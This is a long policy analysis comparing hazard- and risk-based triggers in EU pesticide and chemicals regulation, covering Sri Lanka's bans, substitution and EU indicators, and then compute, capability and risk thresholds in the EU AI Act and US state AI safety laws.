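National authorities would have less freedom to respond to new findings. When they authorise a product, they would have to rely on the latest EU assessment of its active substance, and ask the Commission to act if they thought the assessment was out of date. *X Marks The Spot* (Thin, 2026) reports PAN Europe's objection that governments could no longer use the latest independent research. The Commission reasonably wants to stop countries from reaching different conclusions about the same substance, but a country that spotted a danger first would have to wait for the others.

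Critics also think the shortage of assessors has a simpler remedy. PAN Europe cites EFSA's statement that 50 more experts and stricter rejection of incomplete applications could clear the backlog in about three years. More staff at EFSA would not by themselves solve the shortage in national authorities, where many of the delays begin. But the Commission's proposal would let those authorities ask EFSA for help with their assessments, so the extra staff could ease that shortage too.

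In September 2026, 573 researchers, doctors and other experts asked the European Parliament to pause the bill until someone had independently assessed its effects (Økologisk Nu's *573 researchers and experts warn* (2026)). The Commission had decided against a full impact assessment because it considered the measures highly technical and saw no viable alternatives. A legal opinion published by foodwatch (2026) questions whether the Commission's procedure was lawful. Member states soon came up with an alternative, which cast doubt on the Commission's claim that none was viable.

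### The Council's version and the delayed vote

Many governments doubted that unlimited approvals were safe. The Council of the European Union's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), proposed allowing unlimited approvals only for low-risk substances. Other first approvals would last 15 years instead of 10, and renewals 25 years instead of 15. Candidates for substitution and substances approved under Article 4(7) would keep their current, shorter limits. The draft would also extend many existing approvals by five or ten years to give assessors time to deal with the backlog.

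Member states adopted the 15- and 25-year periods in their negotiating position on 30 September. If officials kept to the timetable, a pesticide approved today would be reviewed after 10, 25 and 40 years under the present rules, but only after 15 and 40 years under the Council's. A review every 25 years is better than none, but a substance could stay in use for about 25 years after researchers first found signs of harm, unless the Commission ordered an earlier check. PAN Europe called the change a limited improvement that did not make up for the broader exceptions and longer grace periods.

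One part of the bill would strengthen the hazard-based approach by letting the Commission cut the permitted residues of the most hazardous banned pesticides in imported food to "technical zero", the lowest level that laboratories can reliably measure. The Brussels Times reports that the Council kept the Commission's plan and extended it to pesticides that pose unacceptable risks to honeybees or groundwater. An impact assessment would have to come first. Several governments had preferred the existing risk-based limits because they feared trade disputes like those described earlier. If both changes passed, the EU could allow a hazardous pesticide on its own farms under an exception while refusing almost any trace of others in imports.

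The Parliament has not yet taken a position. Fox (2026) reports in *MEPs pause a vote on an EU pesticides bill* that its committees had planned to vote after the summer break but had set no date by mid-October. The vote has now slipped to 2027, so the Council will miss its aim of reaching a deal with the Parliament by the end of 2026. The outcome is hard to predict, because the two members leading the Parliament's work want to go further than the Commission, Thin reports, while opposition outside the Parliament has been unusually broad.

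### Where the pressure goes

If a rule does not let officials weigh need and cost when they apply the trigger, companies and farmers make those arguments at another stage. They can contest the classification beforehand, as the makers of mancozeb and titanium dioxide did, or ask for an exception, extension or grace period afterwards. If the EU refuses, they can ask their own government for an emergency authorisation. If a court blocks that, they can ask lawmakers to change the rule.

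Risk-based restrictions face the same pressure for exceptions. The neonicotinoid restrictions came from a risk assessment, yet they led to more emergency authorisations than any hazard cut-off. In the United States, an appeals court cancelled the registration of sulfoxaflor, an insecticide toxic to bees, in 2015, and the EPA then excluded cotton and sorghum from the new registration. In June 2019 the agency allowed emergency use on those crops in 11 states, ten of which had received the same permission for at least four years running. A month later it approved both uses permanently. Demand for exceptions seems to depend mainly on how much farmers rely on a product and whether they have a good substitute.

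The type of trigger has more influence on who weighs harm against benefit. Under a risk trigger, the agency does this in the main decision, which others can read and challenge. Under the cut-offs, much of the weighing moves to national ministries acting for a single season, or to committees that extend an approval while a slow review continues. Critics are right that this can make the real decision less visible. Supporters can reply that an emergency authorisation lasts 120 days and then needs a new justification, whereas a product that passes a risk assessment may stay on sale for 15 years.

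The bans with no exceptions have faced the least pressure to loosen them. The Commission's bill would widen the Article 4(7) exception for threshold carcinogens, presumed reproductive toxicants and endocrine disruptors, but would still allow none for mutagens and persistent pollutants. Lawmakers may find it harder to defend a mutagen. Another possible reason is that few commercially valuable pesticides have these properties, in which case the bans have lasted partly because they cost farmers little.

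Amendments threaten the cut-offs more than exceptions have so far. An exception keeps one substance in use for a few years, but a change to Article 4(7) would apply to every substance the article covers. Changing an EU law at least requires a public proposal and the agreement of the Parliament and the Council, which took 11 months for the cosmetics deal and will take more than a year for the pesticide one. A company can change a voluntary commitment without these steps, as AI companies have done when revising their own safety policies.

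## What the rules did to exposure, harm and substitution

A ban reduces harm only if the substance was harming someone and its replacement does less damage. The EU's list of permitted pesticides grew from 427 active substances in 2011 to 484 in 2018, according to the European Commission, contrary to critics' suspicion that the EU's cut-offs had merely shortened it. The length of the list is weak evidence about safety. The best evidence that pesticide bans can save lives comes from Asia, where governments withdrew acutely toxic products that many people had used in suicides.

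### Sri Lanka's bans

In the mid-1990s Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, 47 per 100,000 people a year, and pesticides accounted for most of the deaths. In 1995 the government banned the last Class I insecticides still allowed, Class I being the World Health Organization's category for the most acutely toxic pesticides. Farmers switched to endosulfan, which also caused many deaths, and the government banned it in 1998. By 2005 the suicide rate had halved. The University of Bristol's *Restricting pesticides could greatly reduce suicide rates worldwide* (2007) reports 19,800 fewer suicides between 1996 and 2005 than in the previous ten years. Changes in unemployment, alcohol misuse, divorce and war did not appear to explain the fall.

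Between 2008 and 2011 Sri Lanka phased out three more pesticides: paraquat, dimethoate and fenthion. In *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017) used police records to see what followed.

| Suicides per 100,000 people | 2011 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pesticide | 8.5 | 4.2 | −50% |
| By other methods | 9.9 | 10.1 | +2% |
| All methods | 18.3 | 14.3 | −21% |

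Suicides were already falling before these bans, so Knipe and colleagues also compared the results with the trend from 2001 to 2010. In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than expected from that trend, with a plausible range of 574 to 1,389. Suicides by all methods also fell, but were only 495 below the trend, which suggests that increases in other methods offset almost half of the reduction. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from separate models. The paper also gives the increase in other methods as 43% in the text but 23% in a table.

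Unemployment was declining over the same period and health care may have improved, but neither is likely to have caused such a sudden drop. Farmers' total pesticide use reached a low in 2012 and then partly recovered, while pesticide suicides kept falling.

*Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) covers 79,780 patients at ten hospitals. Before the 2008–2011 bans, 10.9% of those who had taken a pesticide died, compared with 3.9% between 2012 and 2019. Many people therefore survived a poisoning that would previously have killed them. Most people who survive self-harm do not later die by suicide, so these gains probably lasted.

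Sri Lanka then banned four much less toxic pesticides, including glyphosate and chlorpyrifos, for reasons unrelated to acute poisoning. Pesticides' share of all poisonings did not change, but the patients became more likely to die. Figures from Noghrehchi and colleagues imply that about 3.4% died from 2012 to 2014, before these bans took full effect, and 4.9% from 2015 to 2019. *Trends of poisoning types in Sri Lanka* (Rubbo, Rajapakse and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rise in national data and suggests that people may have turned to more toxic products still on sale. Even at its new peak in 2018, the national death rate was 60% below its 2005 level.

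Sri Lanka's bans resemble both hazard-based and risk-based regulation, so they do not settle the dispute between the two. The 1995 ban on Class I pesticides worked like a hazard trigger, since the WHO classifies pesticides mainly by the dose that kills laboratory rats. But paraquat, dimethoate and fenthion were all in Class II, so a rule limited to Class I would have missed them. The government chose them because hospital data showed that they caused three-quarters of fatal pesticide poisonings, which is closer to regulating by observed risk. Sri Lanka's experience is evidence for banning some dangerous pesticides, but it does not support the EU's choice of which ones to ban, because the EU's cut-offs do not cover acute toxicity.

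The earlier bans also appear to have cost farmers little. Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues (2008), in *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides ... Result in Reduced Agricultural Output?*, compared Sri Lanka's yields with those of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. They found no drop in yields after the 1995 and 1998 bans, in the main crop groups or in 13 vegetables, although two of the banned insecticides had made up 60–75% of the country's imports of their chemical family. Rice became more expensive to grow, but in line with fuel prices and the exchange rate. However, Manuweera worked for the government's pesticide registrar, and a small loss would not show up in national statistics. The government had also made sure that farmers had affordable alternatives for each crop.

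Sri Lanka took much less care in April 2021, when it announced a ban on importing all synthetic pesticides and fertilisers with nine days' notice. It revoked the ban that November, as *“Ad hoc policy decisions” in the news* reports. Because the ban included fertilisers, its effects are weak evidence of the losses that banning pesticides alone would cause.

### Bans and safeguards in other countries

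Studies in other countries mostly agree that bans reduce pesticide suicides. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, found a fall in 19 of 23 studies. *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* (Rubbo, Tu and colleagues, 2025) examined nine newer studies from Asia, all of which reported falls, ranging from 28% to 92%. Only one of the nine had a low risk of bias in every respect, and only five looked at suicides by all methods. Four of those five found a decrease.

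After Malaysia's government relaxed a total ban on paraquat and allowed it on four types of crop, paraquat poisonings increased, according to *Surveillance of pesticide poisoning in an East and a West Malaysian hospital*.

South Korea's results are harder to interpret. It began phasing out paraquat in 2011 and banned several toxic insecticides at about the same time. *Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that pesticide suicides fell from an average of 244 a month to 81. Pesticide suicides were already declining, however, and the estimate of 10,846 deaths prevented ranges from 567 additional deaths to 29,715 prevented. Suicides by all methods averaged 1,120 a month before the ban and 1,121 afterwards. Kim and colleagues found no evidence that people switched methods, since the main alternative they examined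 had begun to rise three years earlier. But because total suicides did not fall, the ban's effect on overall deaths is uncertain.

Locking pesticides away is one way to control exposure. *Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning* (Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2017) tested lockable containers in 180 groups of rural households in Sri Lanka. Farming households in 90 of the groups, chosen at random, received containers, and the study followed everyone for three years. There were 293 pesticide self-poisonings per 100,000 people a year in the groups with containers and 318 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

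This is unusually good evidence for PAN UK's view that safeguards fail when they depend on people's daily behaviour. Earlier pilot studies had found that households locked the containers less often as time passed and struggled to hide the key. The evidence does not show that other safeguards, such as water-soluble bags or limits on a product's concentration, fail. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of systematic reviews, cites a review that found bans more effective than licensing requirements, but the overview rates five of the nine reviews on pesticides as critically low in quality.

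### The EU's indicators

No one has measured the effects of the EU's cut-offs in this way. The cut-offs target cancer, reproductive harm, hormone disruption and lasting pollution, which can take decades to appear and have many other causes, so researchers cannot expect a sudden drop in deaths after a ban, even if the ban works.

The European Commission instead compared the hazards of approved substances in its 2020 evaluation. It found that 2% (about 10 substances on the 2018 list) had a high hazard profile and 37% (about 180) had a less problematic one. These shares are not weighted by use, so a widely used pesticide counts the same as one that is rarely used. They can also improve without any bans as new substances are approved, because about half of the roughly ten applications a year for new substances concern micro-organisms or chemicals that companies expect to qualify as low-risk.

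The EU's first harmonised risk indicator multiplies the quantity of each substance sold by a weight that depends on its legal status: 1 for low-risk substances, 8 for most approved substances, 16 for candidates for substitution and 64 for substances that are not approved. The average total for 2011–2013 is set at 100. By 2019, the official index had fallen by about a fifth.

The weights make the indicator hard to interpret. Suppose a country sells 900 tonnes of ordinary pesticides and 100 tonnes of a candidate for substitution:

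900 × 8 + 100 × 16 = 8,800

If the EU bans the candidate and farmers switch to 100 tonnes of an ordinary pesticide, the total falls by 9% to 8,000. But if statisticians also apply the banned substance's new weight of 64 to past sales, the starting total rises to 13,600 and the reduction becomes 41%, even though people's exposure is the same in both calculations.

The indicator also does not adjust for differences in potency between substances with the same status. If farmers replace 1,000 grams of one pesticide per hectare with 100 grams of another that is ten times as toxic, the indicator falls by 90% even though the danger is about the same.

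A second indicator counts emergency authorisations, with similar weights. It does not account for how much land each one covers, a weakness the European Commission promised in 2020 to address. More than 90% of these authorisations were for products whose active substances the EU had already approved, so a rise in their number does not necessarily mean that farmers are using more banned chemicals.

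Tests of food and water come closer to measuring exposure. EFSA reported that 96.3% of about 111,000 food samples from 2022 were within the legal limits. That is good compliance, but it isn't evidence that bans reduced exposure. A ban usually lowers the residue limit too, so an imported apple with 0.05 milligrams of residue per kilogram may be legal one year and illegal the next, although the person eating it takes in the same amount.

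The European Commission also reported less pesticide contamination in rivers and lakes, although monitoring covered few substances. About 6.5% of the EU's groundwater, by area, still failed its quality standard because of pesticides and their breakdown products. Many of these pesticides were no longer approved, which supports the argument that regulators should stop persistent chemicals early. There were fewer measurements in soil, wildlife and people.

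Ordinary risk assessment does not have a convincing record here either. *Advancing environmental risk assessment (ERA) of plant protection products* (Duquesne, Aldrich and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current assessments do not protect the environment sufficiently, partly because assessors miss the combined effects of products sprayed on the same field or nearby. The team, which includes scientists from EFSA and several national agencies, is now comparing the concentrations that models predict with those found in water. This comparison should help show how well risk triggers work.

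### What the EU and the United States permit

Campaigners often compare how many pesticides different countries have banned. *The USA lags behind other agricultural nations in banning harmful pesticides* (Donley, 2019) identified 72 pesticides that US farmers could use outdoors but that the EU had banned or was phasing out. American farmers used 322 million pounds of them in 2016, more than a quarter of their total pesticide use. Donley works for the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. The EU has since refused to renew its approvals of mancozeb and chlorpyrifos, which remain legal on some American crops.

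The comparison shows that the EU is stricter, but it doesn't show that hazard triggers are the reason. The EU refused atrazine, one of the most widely used weedkillers in the United States, because it contaminated groundwater. Most of the EU's refusals between 2011 and 2018 also followed an ordinary risk assessment.

The number of bans doesn't measure harm either. Ten bans protect nobody if farmers had already stopped buying the products, and a tighter limit on one popular product might protect millions. A ban can also leave people in other countries at risk. *Seeing the similarities* points out that companies in rich countries still make some pesticides that are banned there and export them to poorer countries where pesticide suicides are more common.

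### Replacing one hazard with another

Löfstedt's warning about worse substitutes is well founded for some industrial chemicals. Regulators use the term "regrettable substitution" when a replacement proves at least as harmful as the restricted substance.

Bisphenol A is the best-known example. In 2020 the EU restricted its use in thermal paper, which is used for most till receipts, to protect the unborn children of cashiers. ECHA had predicted that 61% of the EU's thermal paper would contain a close relative, bisphenol S, by 2022. *Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) reviewed laboratory studies of how strongly the substitutes imitate oestrogen. On average, bisphenol S was 0.32 times as potent as bisphenol A, and bisphenol F was 1.07 times as potent. Replacing bisphenol A with the same amount of bisphenol S would therefore reduce this effect by about two-thirds, while replacing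 it with bisphenol F would not reduce it. In January 2023 ECHA added bisphenol S to its list of substances of very high concern, six years after bisphenol A.

Furniture makers did something similar with flame retardants. *Novel and High Volume Use Flame Retardants in US Couches* (Stapleton and colleagues, 2012) tested foam from 102 sofas. Among those bought before 2005, 39% contained penta-BDE, a mixture that builds up in people and wildlife, and 24% contained chlorinated tris. After the American manufacturer of penta-BDE stopped making it, the share with chlorinated tris rose to 52%. Companies had removed chlorinated tris from children's pyjamas in the 1970s because of evidence that it could damage DNA, and California listed it as a carcinogen in 2011.

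Hazard triggers did not cause either problem. The EU restricted bisphenol A in receipts after a risk assessment, and the manufacturer of penta-BDE withdrew it voluntarily. Many European maize growers replaced atrazine with its relative terbuthylazine after a decision about groundwater. In each case, regulators or companies dealt with a single substance while similar ones remained legal. A hazard trigger can prevent this because it covers every substance in the same class. But it works only after someone has tested the substitute and the authorities have classified it, which gives poorly studied chemicals an advantage over well-studied ones until then.

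Regulators could avoid that delay by banning whole groups of related chemicals, but the chemicals in a group are not always equally dangerous. In 2022 ECHA and the member states reviewed 148 bisphenols and concluded that more than 30 needed restrictions. Banning all 148 would have stopped the switch to bisphenol S, but it would also have removed many chemicals that the authorities had no comparable grounds to restrict, in some cases because data were lacking.

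In December 2024, the EU banned bisphenol A in food packaging, along with any other bisphenol that it classifies as an endocrine disruptor or as carcinogenic, mutagenic or toxic to reproduction in category 1A or 1B, with limited exceptions. This was a compromise between banning a single chemical and banning the whole group. Companies gain nothing by switching to another bisphenol with a known hazard, but they may still be able to switch to an unclassified one. A full group ban makes most sense when the chemicals harm people in the same way and companies can easily swap one for another.

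### Costs to farmers and innovation

The largest estimates of what the cut-offs cost come from industry. Steward Redqueen (2016), a consultancy working for European pesticide manufacturers, estimated in *Cumulative impact of hazard-based legislation on crop protection products in Europe* that 75 of about 400 active substances were at risk, and forecast that losing them would cost farmers €17 billion a year. By the end of 2018, the cut-offs could account for the loss of at most 16 substances.

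The European Commission called the evidence on farm output inconclusive, because harvests also depend on many other factors. The number of available products had risen in most member states, but farmers still lacked products for some crops grown on a small scale. A vegetable grower who loses the only effective insecticide can therefore suffer a serious loss that doesn't show up in a national average.

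Bans can also speed up resistance. If growers alternate equally between four types of fungicide and lose one, each remaining type is used for a third of treatments instead of a quarter, which gives fungi more chance to adapt to it. PAN Europe's *Parliamentary hearing on Food & Feed Safety Omnibus* (2026) argues that intensive spraying causes the resistance, and that farmers then use the loss of effectiveness to demand more pesticides. Both points are reasonable. Rotating crops or planting resistant varieties can reduce the damage from losing a fungicide, but growers need time to make those changes.

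It is also unclear how much the cut-offs discourage innovation. Bringing a new active substance to market costs about $301 million on average and takes more than 12 years, according to the industry group CropLife International. The cost covers research and regulation worldwide, so it does not isolate the effect of the EU's rules. The European Commission found that the number of small and medium-sized pesticide firms was falling, partly because of regulatory requirements. These firms tend to work on biological products and other potentially low-risk alternatives, which supporters of the bans want to encourage.

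## Compute, capability and risk triggers in AI rules

Lawmakers writing rules for AI have also worried about burdening small firms, and partly for that reason several have tied legal duties to amounts of computing power that only large companies can afford. Other people would base the duties on what a model can do, how much harm it is likely to cause, who made it or how people use it. The choice of trigger matters less than in the pesticide dispute, because crossing a threshold usually requires an AI company to test, report and take precautions, and rarely keeps a model off the market.

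### Compute as a first filter

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. A common rule of thumb multiplies the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data, and then by six. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

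A model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations would be above the EU's threshold but below the one in several US state laws. A company can calculate the number of operations before training starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024, argues for compute thresholds. Tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive, so requiring them for every new model would ruin many start-ups. Transformer would require tests only above a compute threshold, and restrict a model only if the tests found something dangerous. If a generation of models proved harmless, the threshold could rise. Some alternatives, such as the number of users, can be measured only after release, which may be too late.

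Compute would therefore work much like tonnage in REACH, where it determines who has to submit safety data. Compute and tonnage are both easy to count but don't measure danger.

Compute has become a poorer guide to capability since then. The main example in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) is OpenAI's o1, a model released in September 2024 that performs better when given longer to work on a question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, but almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Maldonado points out in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one. Transformer suggests counting other kinds of compute, or covering any model whose abilities match those of models above the threshold. The second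 suggestion would work only if someone tested the smaller models.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the number would nearly double each year. By 2030, many of these models would be far behind the most capable ones.

Even counting compute can cause disputes. Suppose a company uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations for the main training run, and later refinement accounts for a fifth of the total. The model crosses the American threshold only if the refinement counts, which brings the total to 1.125 × 10²⁶. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should also count failed training runs, or the compute used to generate artificial training data. Lawmakers can settle such questions by writing a rule, although they could not settle the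 biology of endocrine disruptors that way. They may have to rewrite the rule whenever training methods change.

### Capability and estimated risk

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, sees capability thresholds as a compromise. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says capability is more closely linked to harm than compute is, and easier to measure than risk. A capability threshold might apply to a model that can give clear instructions for making a lethal, contagious pathogen. The Forum accepts that such a threshold can miss how people will use a model after release. Maldonado wants Congress to have the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it up to date.

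In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung agree that capability is the more practical trigger for now, but they observe that companies mostly choose thresholds by asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely that is. A threshold chosen this way may be too strict if attackers have no access to the model or society has improved its defences. Critics of the hazard-based pesticide cut-offs make the same complaint. Thresholds chosen separately may also be inconsistent, allowing much more risk from cyberattacks, for example, than from biological weapons.

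They recommend deciding first how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then trace the routes from a capability to the harm, and find the level of capability at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government will accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance a year that a model causes a biological attack that would otherwise have failed. Each year 20 people would seek the model's help with an attack, and its safeguards would stop 90% of them. The most that the model could safely add to each remaining person's chance of success is:

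0.0001 ÷ (20 × 0.1) = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

A model that gave more help than that would cross the capability threshold. If 200 people tried, or if the safeguards stopped nobody, the limit would fall to 1 in 200,000. The calculation resembles the one for a pesticide's acceptable daily intake. But toxicologists can feed the pesticide to rats, whereas no comparable experiment can show how many people will attempt a biological attack.

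Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on terrorists. A company also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. One remedy they suggest is to have a different assessor estimate each step of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the result. They think that, until estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions and help set capability thresholds, but not determine either.

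Their main argument for having risk thresholds anyway is that these deal directly with harm to society, so they can help ensure that companies go ahead only when society would accept the risk. They also argue that a company that has already trained an expensive model will be tempted to decide that its risk is acceptable, and that a limit chosen in advance makes this harder. Such a limit also leaves the company free to find the cheapest way of staying below it, instead of fixing in law safeguards that may soon be out of date.

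Few writers on AI triggers draw directly on chemicals law. Koessler and colleagues come closest, with a survey of risk limits in other industries that includes the transport and storage of hazardous materials. Under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable, and a chance of 1 in a million is acceptable. The corresponding Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. The limits cover different activities, but they suggest that experience with a risk does not produce agreement on how much of it to accept. They concern accidents rather than product approval, so the parallels with REACH and the pesticide cut-offs are inferences from how the laws work.

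### Large developers and particular uses

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach duties to the companies that develop the most powerful models. The trigger might be a company's yearly spending on AI research or compute. They argue that some dangers come from a company's conduct rather than from any one model. For example, a company might fail to protect secret algorithms or to notice an employee sabotaging a safety system. A model's abilities also depend increasingly on the software around it. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies because their products change quickly.

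This approach would also let regulators gather evidence before anyone knows which properties of AI are dangerous. Its obvious weakness is that it could miss a small company with a dangerous model. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar problem when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms can build the most advanced systems, and the gap matters less while that remains true.

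Others think the law should leave developers free to experiment and apply only when someone uses AI for a sensitive purpose, such as choosing whom to hire. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that this can be more burdensome, because every business that uses AI has to comply, and some will decide not to use it. Maldonado would keep both kinds of rule, one for discrimination and surveillance, which depend on how people use a system, and another for catastrophic risks. This seems sensible, because an employer can follow a rule about hiring software, but a terrorist will ignore a rule about using chatbots, so preventing that kind of harm falls largely to the developer.

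### What the laws test

The laws now on the books combine several of these positions. The table sets out the four parts of each trigger rule.

| Rule | Property tested | Who must show what | Effect | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developer must rebut the presumption | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Models shown to be less capable than the most advanced |
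| EU AI Act, banned practices | A listed use | Authorities must show that the practice is on the list | Ban | Narrow ones, such as some police uses |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A listed use | Developer must justify an exemption | Risk management, data quality, human oversight | Some minor tasks |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Large developers set and apply their own capability thresholds | Published safety plans and incident reports | Academic research, in New York |

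The EU AI Act's trigger for models is "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute above a threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. The European Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. Its criteria for doing so include how many people and businesses use the model, which is similar to exposure in chemical regulation.

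This definition is relative, so a model can stop having high-impact capabilities because other models have improved, whereas a pesticide is still a carcinogen when more potent ones come onto the market. If a dangerous ability became common, a model that had it might no longer count as advanced. The relative definition keeps the group of regulated models small, but on the assumption that older abilities are no longer a concern.

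The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, used Epoch AI's figures in *Toward a Federal Framework* to count three models above the 10²⁶-operation threshold and around fifteen more above the 10²⁵ threshold in May 2026. It infers that the US state laws would in practice cover only the developers of those three models, xAI and OpenAI. The count is probably too low, since it relies on outside estimates and companies rarely disclose how much compute their recent models took. Anthropic, which did not develop any of the three, has published a compliance framework under California's law.

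### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties for the most capable models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The duties are broadly worded, so in July 2025 the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to show they comply.

Under the Code, a company must set out in advance how it will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. It must divide each risk into tiers, defined by what a model can do, and include at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It can add risk estimates or other measures. It must then judge whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. The risks it must consider include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

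The arrangement is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend, since its trigger measures capability and is justified by risk. It is one of the few rules here that can stop a release. But the company writes the criteria and makes the first judgement. Signatories normally need outside evaluators too, but CSIS notes that they can go without them if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or if they cannot find qualified experts.

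### Uses presumed to be risky

The European Commission calls the AI Act risk-based, and the Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that the Act does not define these levels by the likelihood and severity of harm. Lawmakers mostly decided in advance which uses were dangerous and listed them.

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices at the top level, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and untargeted scraping of the internet to build facial recognition databases. Eight bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, applies from December 2026.

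The next level covers uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. A tool that marks one college's entrance exams falls into this category along with one that marks millions of papers, although the second could do far more harm. A system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people.

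This is much like the generic risk approach to chemicals, which presumes that certain uses lead to exposure. It takes more account of circumstances than a pesticide cut-off does, since a use at least indicates who might be harmed and how. A listed use also triggers a real risk assessment, as a hazard classification does under REACH. The system's developer has to carry out that assessment and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

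That assessment is not yet compulsory. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved amendments that delay the high-risk rules but keep the law's "risk-based approach" (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The rules will now apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2028 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. The ban on endocrine disruptors had a similar problem when it became law without criteria.

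In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) considers the changes mostly cosmetic, because the high-risk rules are too demanding and the EU has only postponed them. The delay doesn't help a developer whose harmless product is on the list, but it gives the EU time to find out which listed uses cause problems before the rules apply, if anyone collects the evidence.

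### The American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three use the same two triggers, training compute and revenue. Under SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later refinement, must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, the developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

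The revenue test partly does what Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, but it measures revenue rather than spending. A company that had raised billions of dollars from investors and sold almost nothing would avoid the stricter duties, however powerful its model.

The laws also use capability and risk, but they require large developers to set their own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Information that people could easily find elsewhere does not count, so the test depends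 partly on how much danger the model adds.

None of the three laws forbids a company to release a model because the risk is too high. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned a release that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which is close to the test for industrial chemicals under TSCA. Lawmakers replaced that version with a text modelled on California's, and the governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). New York kept some stricter features. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also have a current disclosure statement on file before they develop or operate a covered model in the state.

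Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audits start in January 2028, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives the same start date for the duty to publish a safety framework. Auditors can find that a company has ignored its own thresholds, but they are less likely to find that the thresholds were too high, because the law does not give them a level of risk to compare the thresholds with.

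Supporters see this restraint as a strength. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, argues that compulsory transparency is the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. California has also planned for the numbers in its definitions to go out of date. From January 2027, a state department must recommend every year whether to change the definitions, though only the legislature can change them.

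Congress may override the state laws. A bipartisan House draft would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and Maldonado reports that a federal draft uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. Senators have been negotiating a stronger bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The state laws were still in place in early December 2026.

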